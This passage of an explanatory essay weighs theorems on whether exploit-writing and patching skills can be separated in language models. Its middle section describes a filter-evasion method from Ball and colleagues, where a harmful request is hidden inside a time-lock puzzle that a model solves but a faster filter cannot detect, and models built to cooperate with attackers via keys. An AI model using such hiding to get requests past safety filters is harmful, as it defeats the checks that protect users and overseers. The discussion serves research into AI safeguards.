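The theorem requires a component that keeps behaving in the unwanted way whatever the prompt, and a model that lacks exploit skill may have no such component. A language model gives every possible text some tiny probability, so it can never rule out an exploit completely, but that isn't enough for the proof. A program that typed letters at random could also produce a working exploit by luck, yet it wouldn't contain a component that consistently writes exploits, and no prompt would make it any better at writing them.

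The paper also scores behaviour one sentence at a time, which makes sense for a rude remark but not for an exploit, because an exploit works or fails as a whole program.

### Filters that are weaker than the model

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) is about filters outside the model, although its title sounds like support for Moussouris. Its main proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve.

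A toy puzzle is to start with 2 and square it ten times, keeping only the remainder after division by 77 each time. The results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, so the answer is 16. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can take a shortcut. Squaring ten times is the same as raising 2 to the power 1,024, and the remainders of powers of 2 repeat every 60 steps because (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) is 60. Dividing 1,024 by 60 leaves 4, and 2⁴ is 16. Real puzzles use numbers so large that nobody but the maker can find the two factors, and the maker can choose how long the squaring takes.

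Ball and colleagues show how a user could lock a harmful request inside such a puzzle and hide the puzzle in ordinary-looking text. A model with enough computing time solves the puzzle and follows the request, but a filter that runs much faster than the model can't distinguish the text from an innocent prompt.

The proof shows that every such filter fails for some models. Those models are specially built to look for hidden puzzles and solve them. The researchers describe this behaviour as possibly "contrived", but they reply that attacks which looked artificial in cryptography papers have later worked in practice. Stronger filters also fail in other versions of the theorem, but in those the model cooperates with the attacker through a secret or public key. Another version shows that, for a specially constructed model and definition of harm, a filter on answers can fail even if it has more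 computing power than the model.

Commercial filters also differ from the ones in the main proof, which don't have full access to the model's weights while in use. Anthropic's first-stage probe reads the model's hidden states, so the model has already done some of the computation the probe would otherwise need to do. It is unclear whether that would be enough against a hidden puzzle.

Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model can't guarantee safety, and that judgement has to be part of the model. For the dispute over separating offensive from defensive capability, this is nearly the opposite of what their paper's title suggests. Their conclusion gives developers a reason to try to put that boundary in the weights, but it doesn't show whether they would succeed.

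### What a proof about skills would need

*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) comes closest to a theorem about the weights themselves. It proves that, under certain conditions, no setting of the weights can match one required behaviour exactly on harmful inputs and a different one exactly on benign inputs. The proof relies on the fact that if two very smooth functions are equal throughout one region, they are equal everywhere.

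No function of this kind can equal exactly 0 for every input below 0 and exactly 1 for every input above 1. But $1/(1+e^{-20(x-0.5)})$ is of this kind and stays within 0.00005 of both targets. An error that small would satisfy a developer who wants a model to fail at exploits and succeed at patches.

There is something close to a proof that a model able to repair vulnerabilities can also be used to discover them, because its repairs reveal where the flaws were. This argument is a reduction, a way to turn any solution to one problem into a solution to another with little extra computation. Proving that patching and exploit development are inseparable would require a similar reduction from one to the other.

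No published theorem shows that the repair skill defenders need is enough to build an exploit. Defenders need a model that can restore what an existing program was meant to do, often by changing a few lines. Separation would be impossible if they needed a model that could fix any failing program until it achieved any stated goal. An exploit is a program that achieves a goal, so that model could also write exploits.

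*CyberDualEval* illustrates the gap between a proof of concept (PoC) and an exploit with a flaw in PHP, a language used to run websites. The PoC makes PHP crash under a memory-checking tool, which demonstrates the bug but gives an attacker nothing more. An exploit would have to use the flaw to do something like run the attacker's own code. A defender testing a patch needs the crash, and a reduction would have to supply the remaining steps from the crash to an exploit. It would also have to define the two skills precisely, which is awkward because, as *CyberDualEval* notes, public repositories use "PoC" and "exploit" inconsistently.

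Zhuo and colleagues' argument that attacking skill comes from general reasoning doesn't prove that separation is impossible. It concerns what models learn from ordinary training, and it could be true of every model built so far without being true of all possible weights.

A theorem describing a trade-off would be more useful than one proving impossibility. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the best score a model can achieve on human preferences for a given amount of drift from the original model, and finds that one existing method comes close to that limit. A similar curve for security would give the smallest possible loss of patching skill for each reduction in exploit skill. Deriving it would require a mathematical account of how both skills depend on the weights, which nobody has yet.
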